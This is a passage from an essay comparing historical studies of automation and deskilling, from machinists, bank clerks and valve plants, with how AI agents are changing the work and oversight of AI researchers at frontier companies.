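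The premise about knowledge holds only in part. At Midvale, the machinists' knowledge went into records and a slide rule, and an engineer who doubted a cutting speed could go back to the tests. An agent's knowledge of how to train a model is spread across billions of numerical settings that nobody can read in that way. The company owns the agent and can use what it has learned, so it may come to need the researchers less, as Braverman would expect. But its managers don't understand the agent any better than the researchers do. This is worse for oversight than Taylor's factory, where the planning department at least knew the reasons for its instructions.

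Some Marxist writers have noticed the gap. In a special issue of New Proposals (2026) for the book's fiftieth anniversary, Satomi Mikamoto uses examples from Japanese food manufacturing to ask what happens to the labor process when AI software plans production. The issue's editors suggest that AI may start by sorting management's data and training manuals and eventually displace management, along with conception.

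That had not happened in the Atria Dawn project. According to *Atria Dawn*, researchers remembered lessons from failed runs and used them in the next, while the agent's lessons stayed within the session or its records. In about a third of the tasks with a recorded difficulty, work resumed because a person diagnosed the problem or changed the method. Researchers therefore still held much of the practical knowledge. The evidence on who conceived the work is more mixed. In 55.4% of decisions about methods, the agent proposed an option and a person selected it. Choosing from an agent's list is real judgment if the person could have noticed that the best option was missing, but the records don't show how often people could have done so.

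The cheap labor part of Braverman's argument fits AI research worst. AI researchers are well paid and, as Dijkstra said of competent programmers in 1978, scarce. High pay alone does not refute Braverman, though. His best-known example is a laborer whom Taylor called Schmidt, whose wage for loading iron rose from $1.15 to $1.85 a day while a man with a watch told him when to lift and when to rest. A company also has more reason to manage with fewer workers when they are expensive. The argument fits poorly because Babbage's saving comes from giving the simple parts of a job to cheaper people, while AI companies are giving parts of the job to machines. People then keep whatever the machines cannot do yet, whether it is simple or hard, as Bainbridge described.

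Bainbridge's version also explains better why researchers hand over control. Many of the people who built Atria Dawn ran their agents in modes that skip permission requests, because they did not want long runs to stall. *Atria Dawn* reports that convenience, rather than any deliberate allocation, set the limits of the agents' authority. Braverman could answer that a researcher with a deadline is not choosing freely, and that competition forces employers as well as workers, since he thought the labor market imposed Babbage's principle on employers too. This is a fair reply, and it replaces a manager's wish for control with pressure to produce more. Bainbridge's account also needs that pressure, because it can explain why people are left with odd tasks but not why a company would use the time it saves for more projects instead of for understanding the ones it has.

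Even so, researchers do more than check. Selsam's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* lists designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments, and deciding what to scale up and when, among the bottlenecks that AI has not clearly begun to remove. These are some of the hardest parts of research, and Bainbridge's argument does not imply that they will be automated next. Nobody planned which tasks people would keep, so a company could still choose them deliberately, as critics of Braverman who stress managerial choice would point out.

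## The view that the outcome depends on who designs the work

A company that buys a machine can usually divide the work between the machine and its employees in several ways. On this view, the technology limits the options, and power, cost and habit determine which one the company adopts. If two AI companies had identical agents, one might have its researchers design and question experiments while the other had them approve reports.

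The best-known case comes from metalworking. In *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), the historian David Noble traced how American engineers automated machine tools after the Second World War. He developed the argument in *Forces of Production* (1984), which includes a detailed history of a large General Electric plant in Massachusetts.

### Two ways to put a machinist's skill on tape

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal away until a part has the right shape, size and finish. Machinists worked these tools with cranks and levers, and judged the cut by touch, sound and sight. By the late 1940s, engineers more or less knew how to build controls to move a cutting tool in response to signals on a tape, but getting the instructions onto the tape was harder.

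In 1946 and 1947, General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms found one solution, called record-playback. A machinist made the first part while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back repeated those movements to produce identical parts. Noble calls this "a multiplier of skill", because the machinist still chose the speed and the number of cuts, and the tape preserved those choices.

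Numerical control started from the engineering drawing instead. John Parsons, whose Michigan company made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949 and passed most of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which demonstrated a working machine in 1952. Few of the MIT engineers had ever machined anything. A programmer in an office could describe the part mathematically, work out the cutting tool's path along up to five axes, and break that path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. In theory, the operator only had to load the metal, press start and unload the finished part.

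Record-playback could match numerical control's accuracy, to within a thousandth of an inch, on the parts it could make. The main difference was whose knowledge determined how the part was made, a shop-floor machinist's with record-playback or a programmer's with numerical control. Noble cites a 1968 British study by Erik Christiansen, who found that machinists kept their old pay scale and control of the whole process only where plants used record-playback or another simple system that the machinist could set up. Christiansen found only six record-playback machines, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

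### Why numerical control won

Some of the reasons were practical. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts that needed cutting along four or five axes, which record-playback could not do. Numerical control was also expected to save more on the templates and fixtures that guided conventional machines. The military spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading the technology between 1949 and 1959. In 1955, when only one fully numerically controlled machine existed, the Air Force committed to buying, installing and maintaining more than 100 of them in its contractors' factories. It also promoted a programming language, APT, that required large computers and mathematically trained programmers, neither of which most small workshops could afford.

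Noble thinks these reasons are incomplete. Machinists at General Electric had led the biggest strike in the company's history in 1946, and the engineers who opposed them secretly began the automation project soon afterward. When the company demonstrated record-playback, one visitor asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A consulting engineer who worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of speed and output, whereas numerical control gave that control to management, and asked, "why shouldn't we have it?"

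The Air Force's requirements and money might have been enough to rule out record-playback for aircraft parts, even without any wish to control machinists. That wish better helps explain why record-playback also disappeared from ordinary workshops, whose simpler parts it could have made. General Electric's most popular tape system could still record a machinist's movements, but the company soon stopped mentioning this in the manuals. Low demand could also explain the omission, though customers who had never heard of the feature were unlikely to ask for it.

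### The same machines in Lynn and Kongsberg

Numerically controlled machines still required skill, though their buyers had hoped they would not. Cutting tools wore down, metal castings bent when clamped, and programs contained mistakes, so someone had to watch and intervene. Many manufacturers put unskilled workers on the machines and soon replaced those workers or raised the grade of the job. Operators often set the speed dials at 70 or 80% of the programmed rate to limit their output. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130%. Others locked the dials, which also stopped operators from making the adjustments needed to produce good parts.

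Later machines had computers that let people edit programs on the shop floor. Noble compared General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, both of which used these machines. The two plants had about the same number of employees and made similar products for a similar mix of customers.

At Lynn, operators were not allowed to edit programs, and managers often locked the controls. If a program failed on the evening or night shift, when no programmer was there, the machine could stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg, operators learned programming and routinely did all the editing, sometimes changing a program's whole structure. One programmer said he didn't mind operators changing his work, because "the operator knows best". When an operator was satisfied, the machine produced a corrected tape, and a programmer approved it for storage.

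The approver at Kongsberg signed off corrections from the person who had just made the part, and many of the programmers had once been operators, so both people understood the work. A company could have the same approval step without that shared understanding and get much less from it.

Noble attributes the difference mainly to the Norwegian metalworkers' union. In 1971 the union hired the government-run Norwegian Computing Center to study the new technology. It later won a formal right to take part in decisions about new systems, and the Kongsberg local had a "data shop steward" whose job was to examine them. Noble describes this as a continuing struggle over information in which management was just as well prepared.

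The two plants show that similar machines were compatible with very different jobs, but comparing two plants in two countries cannot show how much the union mattered relative to Norwegian law or local habit. In an American trial that Noble also describes, machine operators worked without foremen and got some training in programming. Morale improved, and turnover and scrap fell. The company ended the trial after a few years, saying that extending the trial's bonus would cost too much. A union official who had supported the trial thought that management was losing control of the workforce.

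B. Kuttner and James Fallows questioned how far the case generalizes in an exchange in The New York Review of Books. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote that aerospace bureaucracies had fewer than 10% of the installed machines. He said numerical control was mostly used in small job shops, where it made the work more skilled. Fallows, a journalist who had reviewed Noble's book, admired the history but was much less persuaded by the implication that automation almost inevitably deskills people. Kuttner's point supports the argument from managerial choice, because it means one technology had opposite effects in different workplaces.

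### Who wrote the programs in American plants

In a 1986 article in Human Systems Management, the management scholar Maryellen Kelley re-examined case studies of many workplaces in several countries and found no general trend toward either deskilling or upgrading. The differences seemed to depend on the form of the technology, labor relations, unexpected technical problems, and how the plant had organized work before. She identified three management approaches. One followed Taylor's scientific management, and the other two let workers participate, with one built around the technology and the other around the workers.

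Case studies can overrepresent unusual plants, so her next study used a national survey. In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), she analyzed responses from 1986 and 1987 by production managers at a random sample of manufacturing plants in 21 industries, stratified by size. She asked what distinguished the plants that let blue-collar workers program their machines from those that did not. Technology and the product market did not fully explain the difference. Small plants belonging to small firms tended to offer the greatest opportunities for upgrading, even after she accounted for technical and economic conditions.

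One plausible reason is that a small firm has no programming department to protect. A workshop with eight employees may not have enough work to keep a specialist programmer busy. If this is right, the result depends as much on the size of the organization as on anyone's beliefs about workers. An AI company that grows from a few dozen researchers to a few thousand could separate planning from checking simply because of its size.

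Kelley (1994), in *Productivity and Information Technology*, then used data from 584 establishments to ask which arrangements worked best. Plants used programmable machines most efficiently when each worker looked after more machines and production workers did more of the programming. Unionized plants were also more efficient than others. Well-run plants may be better both at trusting their operators and at using machines, so the survey doesn't prove that shop-floor programming caused the efficiency. But the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies kept programming in the office because that was most productive.

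These choices seem to have had little net effect on skill across the industry. Keefe (1991), in *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, tracked 57 machining jobs over 30 years and found that average skill fell by about 1% or not at all, depending on the measure. Large gains in some plants may have offset large losses in others, as Kelley's work suggests, or little may have changed anywhere.

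Job design also did not determine the number of jobs. According to *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, industries more exposed to computerized machine tools between 1970 and 2010 raised their productivity and employed fewer production workers, although union members were shielded from the losses. A company may therefore keep good jobs for some researchers while needing far fewer researchers overall.

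### Replacing what workers know or adding to it

Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School made a related argument about information in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Older machines replaced human effort and left little record of what they did. A computer that controls a process also produces data about it, such as temperatures, flows and costs. An employer can use the computer only to automate, which means replacing what workers do and know. The employer can also use the data to help workers understand the process better, which Zuboff called "informating". Her website describes the ability to do both as unique to information technology.

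According to Publishers Weekly's review, Zuboff spent five years studying eight organizations. Her best-known evidence comes from pulp and paper mills, where operators had built up their skills over years of working beside the machinery. Once computers controlled the process, operators increasingly had to work out what was happening inside the equipment from numbers on a screen. This made some of their knowledge less valuable, but it also gave them a view of the whole process that nobody on the floor had before.

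At a mill that Zuboff called Tiger Creek, production workers could at first see the same information on costs and prices as their managers, and they used it to make profitable changes. But managers in her study tended to find such openness threatening. According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast on management research, these managers undermined the benefits and turned the systems toward surveillance of employees. Zuboff thought the hopeful outcome was possible but far from inevitable.

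AI agents also produce a great deal of data about their work. In the recipe B example, with the same agent, a company could give its researcher only the agent's summary, or add the raw scores, the settings and the history of earlier runs. But a mill operator with years beside the equipment could connect a reading to something he had seen or touched, which a new employee could not do. Informating therefore requires a company to give people the time and experience to interpret data, as well as access to it.

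### Generative AI in more than twenty companies

An MIT study, *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), suggests that employers still have this kind of discretion. It draws on dozens of interviews between 2023 and 2025 at more than twenty companies, mainly in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. In most of the uses it covers, workers moved from carrying out a task to supervising it. Supervising could be tedious reviewing, or it could involve interpreting and troubleshooting, which required more skill.

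Some of the contrasts concern the kind of judgment at issue in AI research. Doctors at the Mass General Brigham hospital system tried a tool that turns a recording of a patient's visit into a draft medical note. The hospital system had earlier tried sending recordings to an outside office that wrote the notes. In both cases, the doctor's formal role was to review and approve the note, which she can do well because she was in the room during the visit.

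The pharmaceutical company Bristol Myers Squibb used AI to draft drug approval applications from years of internal documents. The person in charge had not done most of the work described in them. Armstrong and Shah argue that an experienced employee could check the draft, but a novice could not and would need to rely on human experts. Whether "review the output" meant exercising real judgment or completing a formality therefore depended on whom the company assigned.

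Employers also differed in how they used the time they saved. Some software teams reported finishing a week's work in a fraction of the time, which could mean needing fewer people. Others planned to work through projects that had been waiting for years. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on skill requirements and concluded that employers, and even the designers of the tools, have substantial discretion.

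The study is a weaker test than the comparison of Lynn and Kongsberg. The companies used similar kinds of AI for different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the variation in jobs. Armstrong and Shah mostly interviewed managers, who may overestimate their own freedom of choice. Google helped fund the research. The companies were mainly large, established firms outside the AI industry and had only begun to discuss agents near the end of the study.

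### How much freedom competition leaves

An AI company could accept all of this and still say that it has no real choice. If it keeps its researchers close to the experiments and a rival does not, the rival may release better models sooner and attract customers and investment. After a few years, only companies with the faster design would remain, whatever their managers had preferred. Noble's own history gives this argument some support. Aircraft makers' contracts covered their costs plus a profit, so their managers could afford to choose control even when it cost more. AI companies with generous investors may also be able to afford this, but they have much less freedom to take extra time.

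Kelley's results weaken this objection, because machine shops competed too, and the plants that gave production workers more of the programming were no less efficient. In AI research, careful review can also save time. Suppose a company spends three extra days before each large training run re-examining the findings behind it, and this prevents one flawed run for every twenty runs. The reviews save time overall if a flawed run would waste more than sixty days. If it would waste only twenty, a company that cares only about speed will skip the review.

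That calculation includes only the company's losses. The company has a reason to prevent false findings that weaken its model, because it bears the loss, but much of the harm from false findings that make a model dangerous may fall on other people. Competition is therefore more likely to preserve human judgment where it protects a model's performance than where it protects the public.

Defenders of managerial choice can reply that AI companies already design this work. Anthropic chose to automate some of its code review and to leave the scoring rubric for a safety project to people, and OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development if it finds an unacceptable risk. These examples show that companies can choose who reviews what. They are weaker evidence that a company will accept a serious delay, because a promise to slow down is easy to make before the company has to act on it.

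The designer may also be the person doing the work rather than a manager, as when the people who built Atria Dawn switched off their own agents' permission requests. Armstrong and Shah found that employees have a good deal of discretion over how they use AI tools. A researcher with a deadline can quickly remove the judgment from her own job without a manager deciding that she should.

Machinists kept some of their influence regardless of what their managers wanted, because the machines could not produce good parts without them. AI researchers have similar leverage as long as agents need people to fix failed runs and correct bad methods. If agents come to need less help, a company that wants its researchers to keep real judgment will have to choose to spend money on it.

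## What studies of earlier automation found

The three views can be tested against workplaces that automated earlier. Jobs there should require more knowledge and discretion after automation if it moves people up to setting direction, and less if it reduces them to checking. If employers decide which happens, the same machine should have different effects in different workplaces. Economists and sociologists have found examples of all three, so the circumstances of each case matter more than the average effect.

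### Bright's thirteen plants

James Bright, a professor at Harvard Business School, began studying automated factories in 1954 and published *Automation and Management* in 1958. He examined thirteen of the most advanced production systems of the time, including a Ford engine plant, a bakery, a small oil refinery and a coal mine. Braverman summarized Bright's work at length and thought that hardly anyone else had looked closely at how automation changed the content of jobs.

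Bright sorted machinery into seventeen levels, from bare hands up to machines that adjust their own actions, and rated what each level required of the operator. In his example, a metalworker needs dexterity to use a file. A hand-guided power tool takes more skill, because he has to control a stronger machine and know how to adjust it. Once the machine guides the tool, the job requires much less attention and decision-making, and an operator with less training can do it. At the highest levels the machine inspects its own output and corrects itself, and the worker mostly patrols. Bright called this pattern a hump. Required skill rose through level 4, fell overall from level 5, and dropped to almost nothing at the top six levels.

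The hump peaks where the machine supplies the power and a person still controls the machine. A researcher who pasted a chatbot's snippets into code she was writing herself was near that peak, while one whose agent chooses its own method is well past it.

Bright found that some automated plants made up for this by employing more skilled maintenance workers, as many people had expected, but others had less machinery to maintain than before. The most automatic small refinery in the country had 21% of its workforce in maintenance, compared with 50 to 60% at conventional refineries. Another plant had 700 maintenance workers, 80 of them electricians, but needed only three or four people per shift who could repair electronics. This new expert work occupied only about 1% of the maintenance force.

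Bright's hump is weaker evidence than its neat shape suggests, because he based it on his own ratings and offered it as a "suggested average experience". Adler and Borys (1994), in *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, argue that researchers like Bright broke work down into many separate skills but had no way to weigh one against another, so they could not reach an overall conclusion. Ratings also depend on who makes them. Braverman quotes a chemical operator who complained that when the job's grade was under review, his supervisor described the work as though chimpanzees could learn it.

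Bright also rated jobs as managers had designed them, so a low rating for a job that involved only patrolling could reflect the machine, the manager's choices or both.

### One technology on two floors of a bank

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), who also developed the model of routine and nonroutine tasks, studied a large US bank that put the same technology into two departments. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, they called it Cabot Bank. It processed 2.8 million checks a day. Over fifteen months from April 1998, they conducted 25 interviews with workers, supervisors and managers, watched about ten hours of work in each department, and collected the bank's records on productivity and pay. The technology and the organization of work had been stable for decades until the mid-1990s. In 1994 the bank began digitally imaging every check, and it adopted software that read the amounts.

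The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. Before imaging, a proof machine operator did the whole job. She removed staples, keyed in the amount of each check, added up the deposit, and looked for the mistake if the total did not match the customer's slip. These operators earned an average of $10.03 an hour in 1998 dollars, and the bank needed 67 of them for every million checks. After imaging, the bank divided the work as follows:

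| Task | Who did it in 1998 | Hourly pay | Workers per million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove staples and turn checks the same way | Check preparer | $9.51 | 16 |
| Read clear amounts | Computer | – | – |
| Decipher unclear amounts | Keyer | $10 plus a bonus for speed and accuracy | 15 |
| Find out why a deposit does not balance | Image balancer | $11.00 | 22 |

The computer took one task, and managers divided the rest into three narrow jobs. Problem-solving survived, but only the image balancers still did it.

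The upstairs department handled exceptions, the roughly 3% of checks that had a problem such as an overdraft, a stop payment order or a signature that needed verifying. Before the change, each clerk dealt with one type of exception, and a check could pass through three or four levels before reaching someone who could make a final decision. One manager recalled that "people checked their brains at the door". Some customers who were short of cash wrote several checks and then tried to stop them. A single check could then go to three clerks, each of whom saw only part of the problem, and the customer might wrongly pay two fees.

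The vice-president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". Managers asked the clerks what irritated them, and the clerks agreed that the bank should divide the work by customer account instead of by type of exception. A clerk who saw a stop payment order could then expect an overdraft on the same account. The bank gave each clerk 80 hours of training. Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $10.64 to $13.50, and the share of staff in jobs that called for initiative or independent work rose from about 20% to 35%. Managers began to recruit college graduates because they found it hard to teach people to "see the whole picture".

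Autor and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to move information. A paper check can be in only one place. Downstairs, passing it from person to person had probably been impractical, so one operator did everything. Images could easily go to several people, which made specialization practical. Upstairs, images made it easy for one clerk to see everything about an account, and because the exceptions affected one another, separating them caused mistakes. Managers also chose to follow a standard template from the equipment vendor downstairs, while upstairs they consulted the people who did the work.

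By the bank's own figures, redesigning the jobs accounted for about two-thirds of the reduction in staff. Upstairs, 650 workers had handled 65,000 exceptions a day. The reorganization cut the staff to 530 while the clerks still used paper, and imaging then cut it to 470. Other banks bought the same technology but kept their exceptions clerks in narrow jobs.

This supports the view that employers have a choice, but the choice was easier upstairs, because broad jobs there improved customer service and saved money. Broad jobs downstairs would have given up the savings from specialization. The study covers one bank, and Autor and colleagues could not say whether competition would eventually force every bank into the same arrangement. Pay was also becoming more unequal across the whole economy, which may explain part of the raise upstairs.

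AI research is more like the upstairs work. A low score, an old default setting and an odd choice of test questions may each look harmless to someone who sees only one of them. The researcher who recognized that recipe A's score was too low could see them together, like a clerk who knew the whole account.

### Upgrading in valve factories

Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2007) describe a broader case of upgrading in *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?* They visited five American valve factories and then surveyed the industry about changes between 1997 and 2002. The main technology was a later generation of the numerically controlled machines that Noble had studied. One plant needed seven machines to make a typical product in 1980 but only two by 2002.

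Bartel and colleagues asked managers whether each of five skills had become more or less important for machine operators. Managers at most plants said all five had become more important. Those at plants that had bought a new machine were more likely than others to report this for programming, computer skills, problem-solving and engineering knowledge. These plants were also more likely to have introduced technical training, teams and shop-floor meetings. A companion study, *International Differences in the Adoption and Impact of New Information Technologies* (Bartel, Ichniowski and colleagues, 2007), found the same rise in operators' skills in British valve plants.

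Operators of these machines had more to do than the little Bright's scale predicted, partly because the plants changed what they made. Low-wage countries were taking over production of standard valves, and the new machines made it cheaper to switch between products, so American plants moved toward custom orders. Each new design needs a program, a test run and corrections before the machine can make it reliably. An operator who sets up a different valve every few days therefore has more problems to solve than one who runs the same part for a month.

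The operators' jobs became more skilled, but most workers did not share in this upgrading. Each plant that bought new machines gained, on average, one operator of computer-controlled machines and lost about 14 other production workers. Neither group changed significantly in number at plants that bought none.

The skill findings rest on managers' answers, and managers who have just bought advanced machines may be inclined to say that they need highly skilled operators. Managers also reported how important each skill was, which is weak evidence of how much operators could decide. Still, some of the evidence does not depend on opinion. Plants that introduced technical training cut their setup and running times by more than new equipment alone would explain, which suggests that operators' knowledge affected output.

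The operators in custom valve-making gained skill because they had to program and troubleshoot the new machines. Coding agents now do a good deal of both tasks, so researchers may not gain skill in the same way, even though frontier research brings new problems at least as often as custom valve-making does.

### From writing to correcting

Machine translation moved many professional translators from writing translations to post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft. A post-editor still needs to know both languages, so the job may require nearly as much knowledge as before. But the draft already sets the structure and tone of the text, and she has to decide whether each choice in it is bad enough to change.

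The draft also affects what she is likely to notice. A clumsy sentence stands out, but a fluent one that reverses the meaning of the original looks fine until she compares the two, and she may not do that if her fee pays only for a quick reading. The report on recipe B presents a similar problem, because it reads well and the reader can find the fault only by making a comparison himself.

Studies of other work show that the effect of an AI system depends heavily on what the person does with its draft. Crowston and Bolici's *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* compares about a dozen of these studies by how much evaluating and editing each system left to people. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, 453 professionals did writing tasks, some of them with ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished faster and wrote better, mostly by using its text with little or no editing, and the weaker writers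 improved the most. Campero and colleagues had 200 programmers reproduce a web page, half of them with the help of an AI model, and then gave the same task and model to 50 people who could not program. Almost all of the nonprogrammers finished in about the same time as the programmers.

Crowston and Bolici call such results deskilling, meaning that the remaining work requires less skill than the original job. The term is fair for the web page experiment, but less obviously so for tools that help beginners catch up, because an experienced worker may still make the same decisions as before.

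Experience remained valuable when people had to check each suggestion an automated system made. Wang, Gao and Agarwal studied a system that proposed billing codes for medical records, comparing 80 coders who used it with 468 who did not. Everyone who used it became more productive, but experienced coders gained the most because they could tell more quickly whether a proposed code was right.

A study of mutual fund analysts by Kim and Kang examined work closer to research. Half of the 97 analysts received an algorithm's rating of each fund and the factors behind it before writing reports that recommended or rejected the funds. Their recommendations improved in simple cases, but their explanations got worse, especially those of junior analysts, who wrote shorter and less coherent reports. The analysts could pass on a correct conclusion without understanding the reasons for it. That would be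 a serious loss in AI research, because the reason for a result often determines whether it will hold in a larger model.

Jia and colleagues studied telephone sales in which an AI did the simpler part of the work and people did the harder part. The AI called potential credit card customers and screened out those with no interest, so human agents could concentrate on making sales. The best agents were 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the weakest, because they wrote better scripts and answered questions that their training had not covered. The AI handled all of the screening, and the agents did the selling themselves instead of correcting an AI's attempt at it.

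Most of these systems are much weaker than current agents, and the experiments gave people short tasks, so the gains in speed are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The contrast between evaluating a draft and passing it along should remain relevant longer, because it depends on what the person contributes.

### Why the reviews found no single trend

The sociologists Kenneth Spenner and Paul Attewell reviewed research on skill and technology in the 1980s and found no consistent direction of change, partly because researchers meant different things by "skill". Some measured the complexity of the work and others measured the worker's control over it. A job can become more complex while the worker loses control, so the same change can raise skill by one measure and lower it by the other. On complexity, Autor and colleagues cite Attewell's later point that biological research and running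 a large organization are both complex, but any ranking of one above the other is arbitrary.

Adler and Borys found that only one of the studies Spenner reviewed in 1988 on the effects of technology, by Mueller and colleagues in 1969, had measured technology at all. The rest tracked how jobs changed over time and could not separate the effects of machines from those of rising education or workplace politics. Mueller and colleagues surveyed 2,662 jobs and found 228 workers who had stayed in the same job for five years while their machines changed. These workers reported gains in both skill and influence. But an employer who simplifies a job may replace the person who used to do it, so a survey of people who stayed would miss many of the losses.

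Adler and Borys compared manufacturing industries in a single year, combining 1980 census data on 20.3 million employees with government ratings of occupations and the amount of equipment per worker. The more mechanized industries had higher ratings on some aspects of work and lower ratings on others. When Adler and Borys weighted each aspect by how much employers paid for it, they found that skill was slightly higher overall in the more mechanized industries. This weighting assumes that pay reflects skill, after adjusting for social and institutional influences on wages. It also counts a loss of discretion only to the extent that employers would have paid for that discretion.

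Averages can also hide losses among particular groups. According to Naked Capitalism's *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (2019), comparisons of production workers with office staff hid substantial deskilling among production workers from the 1950s on, as automation reduced demand for skilled craftsmen. Automation removed many of the jobs in which people with little schooling could learn a valuable skill.

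### Whether the machine takes the expert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes, as well as on how many. In their account, every worker in an occupation has to do all the tasks that remain. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining ones require more expertise on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it removes the hard tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so pay falls while employment grows.

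Computers took over much of the routine work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks, and the two occupations illustrate the two outcomes. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problems that required specialized knowledge. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and kept counting, weighing and stocking. Between 1980 and 2018, real pay for bookkeepers and accounting clerks rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

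To test the argument more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They counted a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in ordinary English and belong to a predictable field, such as plumbing or ornithology. Across 303 occupations, pay rose and employment fell where automation had removed inexpert tasks, and the reverse happened where it had removed expert ones. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

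Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, who once stood out for their knowledge of local streets. GPS automated that knowledge, which led to many more drivers at lower wages. Drivers still decide when to turn and when to stop, but almost anyone with a license can now make those decisions.

Either outcome is possible for researchers, depending on which tasks agents take over. If agents debug, plot scores and restart crashed runs, researchers keep the expert tasks, as accounting clerks did. If agents also choose the baselines and work out what a surprising result means, researchers are left to read and approve reports, which someone with far less training could do. Companies could then hire the cheaper labor that Braverman described. Even if they didn't, they would have less reason to keep paying for expertise that the job no longer uses.

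However, pay is an imperfect guide to how much judgment workers exercise. Autor and Thompson measured whether a job required expertise, but an expert may have no authority to act on what she knows.

More recent data suggest both gains and losses. In *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) used a US database of occupations to track the abilities, skills and knowledge that jobs required from 2011 to 2025. Within occupations, greater exposure to AI went with higher requirements for certain capabilities, but the more exposed occupations also came to require a narrower range overall. They measured exposure by AI's progress on benchmarks and by scientific and public attention to AI, neither of which measures how much a given workplace used it.

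If researchers follow this pattern, they will do fewer things and get better at them. The bank's image balancers had this kind of job, and they earned more than the proof machine operators who used to do everything. Narrowing jobs is riskier in research, because people often catch a mistake in one part of an experiment using what they learned in another.

### Which conditions hold in AI research

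Jobs improved where the remaining work kept producing new problems, as it did for valve makers who moved to custom orders. AI research also produces plenty of new problems, but this leaves people with real judgment only as long as they handle those problems better than agents do.

Another condition was that the remaining tasks affected one another and one person did them all. Research tasks affect one another at least as much as overdrafts and stop payments do. At the bank, only a person could see the whole account, but an agent that designs, runs and writes up an experiment has seen more of it than the researcher has. A company can largely decide whether to give its researchers a similar view, as the manager upstairs could at the bank.

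Training also helped. AI companies can easily afford it, and their current researchers learned the work by doing it. Evidence from surgeons and endoscopists is relevant to how long such skills last. Even in the best cases, fewer people held the jobs that came to involve more judgment. There were 28% fewer clerks upstairs, and fewer people worked on the floors of the upgraded valve plants. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies might also employ fewer researchers.

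In the earlier cases, mistakes came to light, and AI research meets this condition least well. A deposit can be checked against the customer's slip, and a valve can fail inspection by a thousandth of an inch. The bank's software also passed the checks it could not read to a keyer, so people knew which ones needed their attention. It sometimes misread a check without flagging it, and these errors cost the bank the most because somebody had to trace them later. A false research finding resembles the misread check. If Recipe B's extra 1.5 points were an error, there would be no other figure to check them against, and the company might train several models before anyone looked again.

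People also had time to adjust to earlier machines. In 1999, five years after Cabot Bank adopted imaging, its software could read about 57% of the checks. The best keyers, who deciphered the rest, earned up to $13.50 an hour, the highest pay in the department. Their advantage was already shrinking as better software left them fewer checks, but this took years. In the department upstairs, the bank needed about two years to redesign the jobs and bring in the images, and the new jobs still made sense when it finished.

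On the Atria Dawn project, agents' actions per human prompt more than doubled in four weeks. If an AI company spent two years building jobs around the tasks its agents could not do, the agents might be doing most of those tasks before the jobs were ready. A safer plan would be to choose the decisions that people must be able to judge and keep people involved in the work behind them, even after agents can do that work alone. None of the employers in these studies had a reason to try that, because they were happy to let a machine do whatever it could do well.

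## What AI researchers now do

The companies that build frontier models have begun to publish figures on how their own work is changing. Most of these figures count what computers log automatically, such as lines of code and hours of agent activity. They therefore measure execution much better than conception or checking, which often leave no record.

The main figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026).

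| Company | Finding | Period | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code | May 2026 | Lines of code added to the production codebase |
| Anthropic | The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | April to June 2026 | Lines of code |
| Anthropic | Claude "led" about 26% of AI R&D work | August 2026 | A sample of about 15,000 tasks, which Claude rated |
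| OpenAI | Agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday | Mid-August 2026 | Agent running time, in eight-hour days |
| OpenAI | People intervened at least once in over half of successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours | Six months to summer 2026 | Agent sessions whose outcome an AI classifier could establish |

### Code and experiments

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. The figure of more than 80% is probably a little low, because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's code and other software generated some of the remainder. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

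Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The rise and Claude's share of the code are also weak evidence of how engineers spend their working hours. Engineers' own share, a fifth of eight times the old volume, is 1.6 times the old volume, so they could be writing more code by hand than in 2024. They probably aren't, but the evidence for that comes from employees' accounts, including one from an employee who reported having written none for about five months.

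OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays has a similar problem. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it means 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work, with several agents often running at once. An hour in which an agent makes no progress adds as much to the total as an hour in which it solves a problem. The total also doesn't show how widely use varies between people. The median user in OpenAI's research organization used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, while the user at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in that organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

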